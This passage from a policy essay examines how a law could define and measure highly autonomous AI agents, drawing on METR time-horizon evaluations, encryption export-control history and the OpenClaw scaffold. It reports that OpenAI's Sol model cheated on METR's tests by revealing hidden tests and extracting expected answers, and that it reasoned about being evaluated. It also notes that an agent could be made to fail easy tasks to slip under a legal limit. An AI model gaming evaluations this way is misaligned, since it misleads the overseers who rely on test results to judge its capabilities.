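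This comparison is a little unfair, because a cluster's real performance isn't simply the sum of its parts' performance either. Export officials avoid the problem by using a theoretical total that real performance cannot exceed. Regulators have no comparable total for agents. They can add up an agent's computation, but the sum is a poor guide to the most that the agent can do, as the million-step experiment with a small model showed. An inspector can show that a hall of chips is not a supercomputer by adding up the chips' theoretical performance, but has to test a whole agent to show that it is below a capability limit.

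## One model, three time horizons: the difficulty of measuring autonomy

Even specialists can test an agent at length and still be unable to say how capable it is. METR, a non-profit, rates AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three very different time horizons, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

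Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's interim submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
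|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs, for example, left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

A statute would have to choose one of these rules. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether an agent can do the work. But an agent that breaks into the test software to find the answer has arguably shown a skill that worries legislators more than honest programming does. Under METR's usual rule, the break-in would lower the agent's score and might keep the agent legal.

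### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. An agent then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or failure.

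The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* in a form equivalent to

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the agent's results. Setting the probability at 80% gives a time horizon of *h* / 4^(1/*β*). If *β* were 1, the 80% figure would be a quarter of the 50% figure. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *β* is about 0.6, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours becomes an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes.

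The curve is this shallow because the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third, and its results on the rest varied from run to run.

The same formula would give Opus 4.6 a 99% time horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. In a January post on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If a legislature used near-perfect reliability as its test, nobody could currently measure whether a model met it.

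METR also fits one curve to all the tasks, so better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon and raise its 80% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The reverse should also be true, so the owner of an agent near a limit on the 80% horizon might get it under the limit by making it fail a few easy tasks.

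Equal steps along the scale are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A statute that raised its threshold from three minutes to 30 would exempt few additional systems.

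The scale is least reliable at the top, the range that matters most for a ban on highly autonomous systems. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and that people had been timed on five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. METR also warns that any horizon above 16 hours measured with these tasks is unreliable.

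METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did much worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful.

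### Competence and autonomy

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person. People often take them to be the length of time an agent can work by itself, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* introduces the measure that way, but METR explicitly rejects that interpretation in its guide to the measure. An agent that succeeds at a task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

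The tests also don't measure how much freedom an agent has. METR runs every agent without human input, so its results show what each one can do unsupervised. The example agent would have the same time horizon whether its owner normally approved every step or never checked on it. In contrast, a short script that deletes old files every night runs unsupervised, although it has almost no competence.

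In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy by the user's role. They treat it as the designer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is or where it operates.

| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share planning and execution |
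| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it needs approval or cannot continue |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user monitors it and can stop it |

These levels come closer than a time horizon to what Aguirre's definition means by acting without significant human oversight. They are also easier to change. The example agent moves from level 4 to level 5 as soon as its owner switches off its requests for permission, even though its competence has not changed. A readiness clause would therefore put most agents at level 5, so the levels would no longer distinguish between them.

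An inspector could assess an agent's level of autonomy by reading its scaffold. Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose scoring the code that runs an agent on its possible impact and the oversight it allows, and demonstrate this on the AutoGen framework. Inspection is cheaper and safer than a test because nobody has to run the agent. It would work well for the example agent, whose scaffold is ordinary software. However, the method is incomplete because an inspector can't read a model's competence from its weights in the same way.

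A third way to measure autonomy is to observe how people use agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Counting approvals alone would therefore understate how closely some experienced users supervised it. Anthropic can collect these figures because Claude runs on computers the company controls or rents. Outsiders have no equivalent records for an agent on a private server unless the server's owner provides them.

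A workable definition probably needs to include both competence on long tasks and the absence of meaningful human control. Clause 5(4) of ControlAI's draft comes close to combining them, because it depends on which skills a system can exercise when human involvement is only nominal. But the draft gives no measure of how well the system must exercise those skills.

### Trying out an eight-hour threshold

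Suppose a statute filled that gap by defining a system as highly autonomous if it can complete, without human direction or approval, tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with a success rate of at least 80%. Eight hours is a working day, and 80% is the higher of the two success rates that METR publishes.

The table applies this threshold, and a looser one at 50% success, to figures that Metavert took from METR's data file on 6 October 2026, before the November update. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

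| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Eight hours at 50%? | Eight hours at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | Uncertain | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | Uncertain | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | Uncertain | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | Uncertain | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | Uncertain | No |
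| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | Yes | No |

At 80%, the eight-hour threshold is easy to apply but would have permitted every model in the table, because even the highest upper limit is 6.7 hours. At 50%, the intervals for five of the six models include eight hours, so a court couldn't confidently place them on either side of the threshold. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, a reasonable change in method, reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes, which moves it below the threshold.

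The 80% results would become less clear as models approached the threshold. In the table, the 50% horizon is between four and ten times as long as the 80% one. A model that reached eight hours at 80% would probably have a 50% horizon of 34 to 82 hours, well above the 16 hours at which METR's January task suite stops being reliable. If an examiner ignored the curve and used only the 31 longest tasks, a success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if the tasks were independent. Cheating is also more of a problem on long tasks. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

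Nobody has measured the example agent. A rough estimate can assume that its best component is as good as the leading open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's index. Metavert gives METR's latest doubling time as about 129 days. At that rate, the best closed model's 80% time horizon would grow from 3.1 hours in April 2026 (Mythos Preview) to eight hours in October 2026, and the best open-weight model would reach eight hours in February 2027. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview alone puts the second date anywhere from September 2026 to June 2027. If the assumptions hold, the example agent's owner can't tell whether it is legal for now or already banned.

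### Which tasks count?

The estimate also assumes that METR's tasks are the right ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports much lower success for the company's own agents on its researchers' work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures had risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March, but were still far below 80%. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

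Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. The critics have a good explanation for the difference. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a task was done well. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that mistakes rarely carry a penalty in METR's tasks and that agents rarely have to economise on a limited resource, as METR itself acknowledged. Even the newest models have trouble with ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

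The choice of subject affects the measurement even more. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. By that ratio, an agent with an eight-hour horizon in programming might manage only five to 12 minutes of clicking through web pages. A ban on *general* AI would have to specify whether one long horizon is enough or the agent needs long horizons in most kinds of work.

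METR's idea of a long task also excludes some dangerous work. Under it, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are independent. An agent that wrote a million fraudulent messages, each tailored to its victim, might likewise have a time horizon of only a few minutes. This convention is sensible for studying competence, but a law that used it would need a separate rule for large-scale harm.

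A regulator would have to revise the tasks regularly, and each revision can change the legal status of systems that have not changed. When METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. Under a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have been permitted before the expansion and banned after it.

### The effect of the scaffold and the budget

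The scaffold made surprisingly little difference in METR's tests. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that their developers had tuned for their own models. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. In Triframe, which is more elaborate, some copies of the model propose actions, others rate them, and the software carries out only the best. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex than in Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

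This seems to conflict with the ARC-AGI-3 results, where a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by more than 35 points. The results probably differ because METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good, whereas the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded most of what the model had worked out. If so, an examiner who uses a competent scaffold doesn't need to find the perfect one. But METR tested only two models here, and neither comparison included an agent that combines different models, as the example agent does.

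More computation did not help much either. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code a budget of 32 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), four times the original, its time horizon barely changed. GPT-5's results suggest why. If an assembler ran GPT-5 many times on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and picked out a correct answer whenever there was one, the success rate would rise to about two-thirds at most, still short of 80%. Extra runs would not help with the tasks that the agent always failed.

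Money could matter more for work in which each improvement builds on the last. METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above those budgets human researchers gave better value. The results don't show whether an agent could finish the work if its owner didn't care about the cost. A statute would therefore need to state a budget as well as a success rate, or an owner could argue that the examiner had spent an unrealistic amount.

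### Showing that a capability is absent

An agent that completes long tasks honestly and reliably in a test has the capability, but a failure shows only that it failed on those tasks, with that scaffold and budget. Someone else may get a better result a month later. The agent might also perform differently because it recognises the test. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but did not report that the model had deliberately underperformed.

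METR deals with this problem partly by comparing new models with existing ones. It had no reliable time horizon for Sol. Instead, it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the most capable existing models and could not fully automate AI research. METR had earlier judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, to be a low-risk improvement, partly because its measured horizon was in line with the trend. This reasoning is sensible for a series of similar models from one company, but much less reassuring for a new combination of three models, which may have no earlier versions for comparison.

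The outcome of a case may therefore depend on who has to prove what. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would have to prove the capability beyond reasonable doubt. With a threshold of eight hours at 50% success, it could probably do so for only one model in the table, Mythos Preview. A licensing system can put the burden on the applicant instead, as Aguirre does when he requires a safety case, but somebody must first establish whether the system is in a tier that requires one.

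The person who assembled the example agent could not run the official test at home, even if they wanted to obey the law. An evaluation by METR involves about a thousand runs, takes at least one or two weeks and needs several people to review suspected cheating. Most of the tasks are also private, because a developer could train a model on published ones.

A legislature could reduce this unfairness by using the two ends of the confidence interval for different purposes. If the upper end exceeded the threshold, the owner would have to submit the system for an official test at public expense. Criminal penalties would apply only if the lower end also exceeded the threshold. With the 50% threshold, all six models in the table would need further testing, but only the developer of Mythos Preview could face prosecution.

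### Graded standards and expert judgement

Supporters of a capability-based ban can fairly object that law rarely demands this much precision. In English law, driving is dangerous if it falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and juries apply that test without a unit for measuring careful driving. Judges also hear cases in which experts disagree about the causes of an illness or the value of a business.

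ControlAI's draft relies on this kind of judgement in its test of "material improvement", which compares a system with its earlier version. This comparison is easier than measuring autonomy on an absolute scale. METR notes that its margins of error are somewhat smaller when it compares two models, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. An expert could run the example agent on the same tasks, with the same budget, before and after its owner added a tool, and describe the difference to a court with some confidence.

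However, the comparison cannot show whether either version is dangerous. The main offence in the Sanders–Casar bill depends on an absolute level of ability, on which experts disagree more than they usually do about driving. Both sides could cite real measurements, with a prosecution witness pointing to a time horizon of 17 hours and a defence witness replying that leading agents complete fewer than half of OpenAI's own three-hour tasks.

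Expert judgement is therefore most useful for deciding who needs a licence or a closer inspection, since a mistake there leads to delay and expense rather than 20 years in prison. The judgement also depends on what the expert can see. To assess Sol, METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, a version without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. In exchange, OpenAI had the right to review and approve what METR published, and METR cautions that the public should not treat the result as robust formal oversight. The example agent's owner could give an examiner complete access to the models and the scaffold, but would have no test results from a developer and might not know how the models were trained.

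## Encryption software: controlling something that can be copied for nothing

Even if an examiner proved the example agent illegal, its owner might already have sent copies to others. The United States had this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Officials worried that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their messages. Their rules included a numerical cap and a control on software built to accept encryption that someone else would add. The second control is a direct precedent for regulating scaffolds.

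### A cap on key length

Each additional bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 × 10^12 possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in about nine days, but would have needed around 10^20 years for a 128-bit key. Later that year, the government raised the general limit to 56 bits.

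Key length, like training computation, is easy to state and check, and cheaper hardware made limits on both outdated. But faster computers made the permitted encryption too weak to be worth buying, while better training methods make the permitted AI models stronger.

People could also assemble stronger encryption from components within the 56-bit limit. The usual 56-bit method was the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Applying DES three times with three different keys produces triple DES, a much stronger method.

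| Method | Total key length | Operations needed to find the keys |
|---|---|---|
| DES once | 56 bits | 2^56, or 7 × 10^16 |
| DES twice | 112 bits | About 2^57, or 1.4 × 10^17 |
| DES three times | 168 bits | About 2^112, or 5 × 10^33 |

Applying DES a second time, with a different key, adds very little security. An attacker who has one message in both plain and encrypted form can encrypt the plain version with every possible first key, decrypt the encrypted version with every possible second key, and look for a match between the results. This takes an enormous amount of memory but only twice as many operations as breaking DES once. As with AI models, the strength of the combination isn't the sum of the strengths of its parts, but cryptographers can at least calculate it.

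*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), an export-control rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, required companies that combined different algorithms in one product to explain how each applied to the data. They also had to describe how the software prevented users from modifying the algorithm or the range of possible keys.

### Software with a hole in it

A company could also try to avoid the limits by leaving the encryption out. It might export an email program with a socket for an encryption module that a customer abroad could get from somebody else. Engineers called this "crypto-with-a-hole". The Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) equates it with a product with an "open cryptographic interface".

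The government restricted programming interfaces for cryptography before it published a definition of them. In *Export licensing*, a rule from the late 1990s, the Bureau of Export Administration noted that several commenters wanted looser treatment of these interfaces. The definition, published in January 2000, covers a mechanism "designed to allow a customer or other party to insert cryptographic functionality" without the manufacturer's help. It excludes interfaces limited to a fixed set of algorithms and key lengths, as well as general programming interfaces, which accept encryption or anything else and contain no encryption of their own.

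A manufacturer could close an interface by making the product accept only modules with the manufacturer's digital signature, as Microsoft did with Windows. Customers could still add encryption, but only if Microsoft had approved it, so the government had a company it could hold to account.

*Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* also deals with "dormant cryptography", which is present in a product but doesn't work until the manufacturer activates it. The rules covered both the inactive product and whatever activated it. A similar rule for AI could cover both an agent sold with its autonomous mode switched off and the file that switches it on.

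The interface rule survived the general relaxation of encryption controls in 2000. From January, companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a technical review. Products that qualified as retail could also go to foreign governments, provided, among other conditions, that users could not "easily" change the encryption. But the Bureau of Export Administration excluded open interfaces from this relaxation, except for exports to subsidiaries of American companies. A company could therefore sell a foreign bank a finished product with 128-bit keys after a review, but needed a licence to sell it a product with an open interface. The distinction has some logic, because a reviewer can examine a finished product but cannot know what a customer will add through an open interface.

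The final rule of October 2000 (Federal Register, 2000) allowed exports of open interfaces to the European Union and eight other countries, but exports elsewhere still required a licence. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, as the agency is now called, was still using the January 2000 definition word for word. Under its current table, exports to all customers outside a list of favoured countries still need a licence.

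### An interface rule for scaffolds

The table applies each part of the encryption rule to AI scaffolds.

| Part of the rule | Encryption example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Covers products designed for insertion | An email program that accepts any encryption module | A scaffold that accepts any model |
| Only if the manufacturer's help is unnecessary | The program doesn't check for a signature | The owner types the model's name into a settings file |
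| Excludes fixed functions | Built-in algorithms that the customer cannot change | A coding agent tied to one company's model |
| Excludes general interfaces | An operating system that passes data to any program | A programming language or web browser |
| Exempts public source code | A free encryption program published online | Most free scaffolds |

The example agent's scaffold fits the first two rows, since it was built to accept models and its owner could insert them without help. The encryption rule does not depend on how strong the inserted encryption will be, so an inspector only has to read the software. A similar rule for AI would have an advantage over a capability-based definition, because it would not require measuring autonomy.

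It would also cover too much harmless software. A scaffold that accepts any model can run a weak one that sorts email, and programmers have good reasons to want software that works with models from several suppliers. The encryption rule was tolerable partly because it only required a licence for some exports and never restricted use inside the United States. The same wording would be very hard to defend in a domestic ban with prison sentences.

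Both rules of 2000 exempted publicly available source code, even if it provided an open interface. This exemption, in the last row, matters most because a legislature that copied it would leave out nearly every scaffold a hobbyist is likely to use. A legislature that omitted the exemption could require scaffolds to accept only approved models, but anyone with the source code could delete the check. Signatures worked for Windows because customers received a finished program they could not readily alter.

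### Source code as speech

The exemption for public source code, the version of a program that people write and read, followed years of litigation over free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The export rules required him to get a licence before putting the source code online. He sued, and in 1997 a district judge found that the rules unlawfully restrained speech, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

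In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. It found that the rules operated as a system of licences for publication and lacked the strict safeguards such a system needs, such as a deadline for decisions. The majority regarded source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate, but stressed that not all software is expression, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* notes. Judge Myron Bright gave the majority its second vote but saw merit in the dissent, which regarded encryption code mainly as a working tool.

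The Ninth Circuit withdrew the 1999 opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then changed the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without a rehearing. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the case ended in 2003 without another appeals ruling on the question. The 1999 opinion is not binding precedent, although people often cite it as settling that code is speech.

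*Junger v. Daley*, an April 2000 decision by another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, is a firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing such code but said the electronic version would need a licence. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code because programmers exchange ideas in it. But it added that what the code can do matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. It too sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules.

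The government had relied from the start on what code can do. Its rules stated that encryption software was controlled because of its "functional capacity" to encrypt, not because of any information it might convey. Capability-based definitions rest on the same reasoning, and Junger's case suggests that American judges will take it seriously without treating it as decisive.

A scaffold is ordinary source code that people read, discuss and improve, so requiring a licence to publish one would face much the same objection as the encryption rules did. Model weights are a harder case. Nobody reads a trillion numbers to learn an idea, so weights are more like the working tool in the Ninth Circuit dissent, but researchers also publish them so that others can check and extend their work. Running an agent is the easiest of the three to regulate, because a ban on operating a dangerous machine doesn't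 target publication.

Files for 3D-printed guns raise the same question about code that does something dangerous. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a third appeals court, refused to let Defense Distributed publish such files while its lawsuit continued. The majority gave priority to national security and did not decide whether the files were protected speech. A 2020 Commerce Department rule controlled gun files posted online if they were ready to load into a printer or machine tool to make a gun or its frame. Under that approach, an installer that downloads three models and starts an agent would be easier to regulate than an article explaining how to build such an agent.

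### Intrusion software and the people who test it

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that had agreed on the new formula for computer performance, added controls related to "intrusion software" because governments were concerned about companies selling spyware to repressive regimes. The definition is functional. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's version, intrusion software is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path of execution so that outside instructions can run.

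The controls applied to products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the intrusion software itself. This was meant to cover spyware companies' control systems without criminalizing victims who crossed a border with an infected phone.

Security researchers objected that their own tools performed the functions described. Companies hire testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and the testers need software that defeats protective measures. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might need a licence to send that company a working demonstration. Some defensive programs also change how other programs run, for example to repair a fault without restarting a computer. The definition excluded debuggers and a few other common tools, but this short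 list could not cover everything researchers did. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in 2015, the criticism was so strong that the government went back to its partners to renegotiate.

In December 2017, the Wassenaar members narrowed the activities that the controls restricted but left the functional definition much the same. They changed the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", excluded tools limited to authorized software updates, and exempted the sharing of technical knowledge to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

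ControlAI's draft of the British bill could use similar exemptions. One for authorized security tests would protect an owner who gives an agent hacking tools to test their own network, without weakening the definition of the skill. But it would have to depend on what the owner was permitted to do, and an autonomous agent might not stay within those permissions.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added AI model weights to its export controls as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it did not apply to open-weight models, however much computation was used to train them, or to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one.

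The second exclusion was sensible, since restricting a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. But it also let a single publisher loosen the control for everyone by releasing a stronger downloadable model. It also required deciding which of two models was more powerful, so even this compute-based rule depended partly on measuring capability.

The example agent's models were outside the control twice over, because each used less than 10^26 FLOP and anyone could download them.

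Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the department announced that it would not enforce it. The rule legally stayed in effect, though people often describe the announcement as a withdrawal, because the department had not gone through the procedure for rescinding it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies might still face some risk because the government has five years to bring cases. The control on weights formally ended only on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

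Nobody ever enforced the control, so its history provides little evidence about whether restricting the export of weights would have worked. The department gave political and economic reasons for abandoning the rule, calling its policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Still, officials who wanted to control the most advanced weights did not try to control published ones.

### What a copy costs

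A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can transfer it in about 2.2 hours. The three models in the example agent are probably smaller. Its eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total if they are the usual version of the H100, and the models must fit within that if the chips hold all three at once.

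| Item | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scaffold (assumed size) | 10 megabytes | 0.08 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| The most that the eight chips can hold | 640 gigabytes | 85 minutes | 14 hours |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |

Each recipient can also make more copies. If everyone who had the trillion-parameter model sent it to one new person every 2.2 hours, a single copy would become more than a million after 20 rounds, or about 44 hours. Real distribution would be slower because most people have no use for such a large file, but the time needed for copying would do little to limit it.

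Guns and drugs differ from software because each unit takes material to make, so a seizure leaves the seller with less to sell. If police seize the example agent's server, they stop that server, but a copy on a portable drive works as well as the original.

Storing a thousand copies of the example agent on disks costs very little, but running them all at full speed requires a thousand servers, with 8,000 chips in total. The owner can share one server among many tasks, but then each task gets less computing time. A limited material input therefore constrains the use of software, though not its possession.

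### Controls that copying defeats, and those it leaves

Copying defeats some controls almost completely and hardly affects others.

| Control | Effect of copying | Usefulness against the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a published model | Defeats it, because nobody knows who has copies | None |
| Stopping files at the border | Mostly defeats it once a file is public | None |
| Duties on developers before release | Leaves them intact | Only for future models |
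| Removal from hosting websites | Weakens it, though fewer people will find the file | Little once the owner has the models |
| Control of chips and data centres | Leaves it intact | Little, because eight chips are easy to miss |
| Ban on running the agent | Leaves it intact | Depends on someone finding the agent |

Export controls can still protect model weights that a company keeps secret on its own computers, as most leading developers do. A rule against sending the weights abroad applies to an identifiable exporter, and security measures can make theft harder. The control of January 2025 dealt with weights of this kind. Encryption officials made a similar distinction in 2000. They kept reviewing commercial products from known companies, but for public source code they asked only for an email with its internet address or a copy. They did not treat posting the code as knowing that it would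 reach a prohibited country, and they did not require the publisher to screen the people who downloaded it.

Once a model is public, a new rule can change what the developer publishes next and what hosting websites offer, but not what people already have. An interface rule has the same weakness. A regulator could require the next version of a popular scaffold to accept only approved models, but users could keep the old version.

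American policy has recently moved further towards controlling hardware. The regulation that removed the control on weights in November 2026 also created one on remote access to computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide the computing power of more than about 760 H100s to a company based in China or certain other places. Linked data centres that share work count together, which closes the loophole that the older supercomputer definition leaves for two halls a mile apart. Chips already installed can also need a new authorization if the data centre starts serving a restricted customer. Copying a model does not get round these rules, because running the copy still takes computing power.

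The example agent uses about a hundredth of that amount, so a similar rule at home would not affect its owner. A ban on running the agent would apply to the owner and everyone else with a working copy, but officials would still have to find them. Their best chance may be through the services the agent uses. An agent that earns money needs a bank or payment account, and one that writes to strangers needs an email provider. Those companies could report activity that looks automated and harmful. But they would see only what the agent did through their own service, and they might never notice an agent that stayed on its owner's server and wrote software.

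## OpenClaw: an autonomous agent built and spread by hobbyists

The example agent is hypothetical, but during 2026 many people set up similar agents at home. They used OpenClaw, a free scaffold that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began in November 2025. OpenClaw contains no AI model. The user connects it to one, gives it access to files and accounts, and sends it instructions through a messaging app. Several people and companies therefore contribute to each agent, and it is not obvious which of them would break a ban.

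### From a one-hour prototype to a foundation

Steinberger had sold a successful software company and spent three years away from work before he began experimenting with AI tools in 2025. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Рік лобстера або як OpenClaw змінює майбутнє вже зараз*, a Ukrainian profile, he made the first prototype in an hour by writing a few lines of code to connect WhatsApp to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On a trip to Marrakesh he sent it a voice message. He had written no code to handle audio, and the file had no extension to identify its format, but the agent replied about ten seconds later. Presumably the model worked out how to process the file, in which case even Steinberger could not have listed everything his agent could do.

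Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, traced OpenClaw's names through its version history. The project began as Warelay on 24 November 2025, then became CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot and, on 30 January 2026, OpenClaw. Steinberger dropped the name Clawdbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic.

The project spread very quickly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a personal copy of the code. The table combines figures from Willison and two sites that track such projects, Ecosyste.ms and Trendshift (*openclaw/openclaw*).

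| Date in 2026 | Stars | Forks | Contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 117,532 | 16,578 | – | Ecosyste.ms |
| 15 February | 196,000 | – | 600 | Willison |
| Later (undated) | 394,500 | 87,800 | 2,390 | Trendshift |

Stars measure interest, and nobody has published a reliable count of users. In mid-2026 the OpenClaw Foundation claimed that people were creating 4.5 million new agents every week, but it did not explain how it counted them, and one person can create many agents. *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish retrospective in Xataka, says its writer has killed more OpenClaw agents than virtual pets. Xataka also reports that 42,000 installations were at one point exposed on the internet. That figure is firmer, but it probably greatly underestimates use because it excludes installations that outsiders could not reach.

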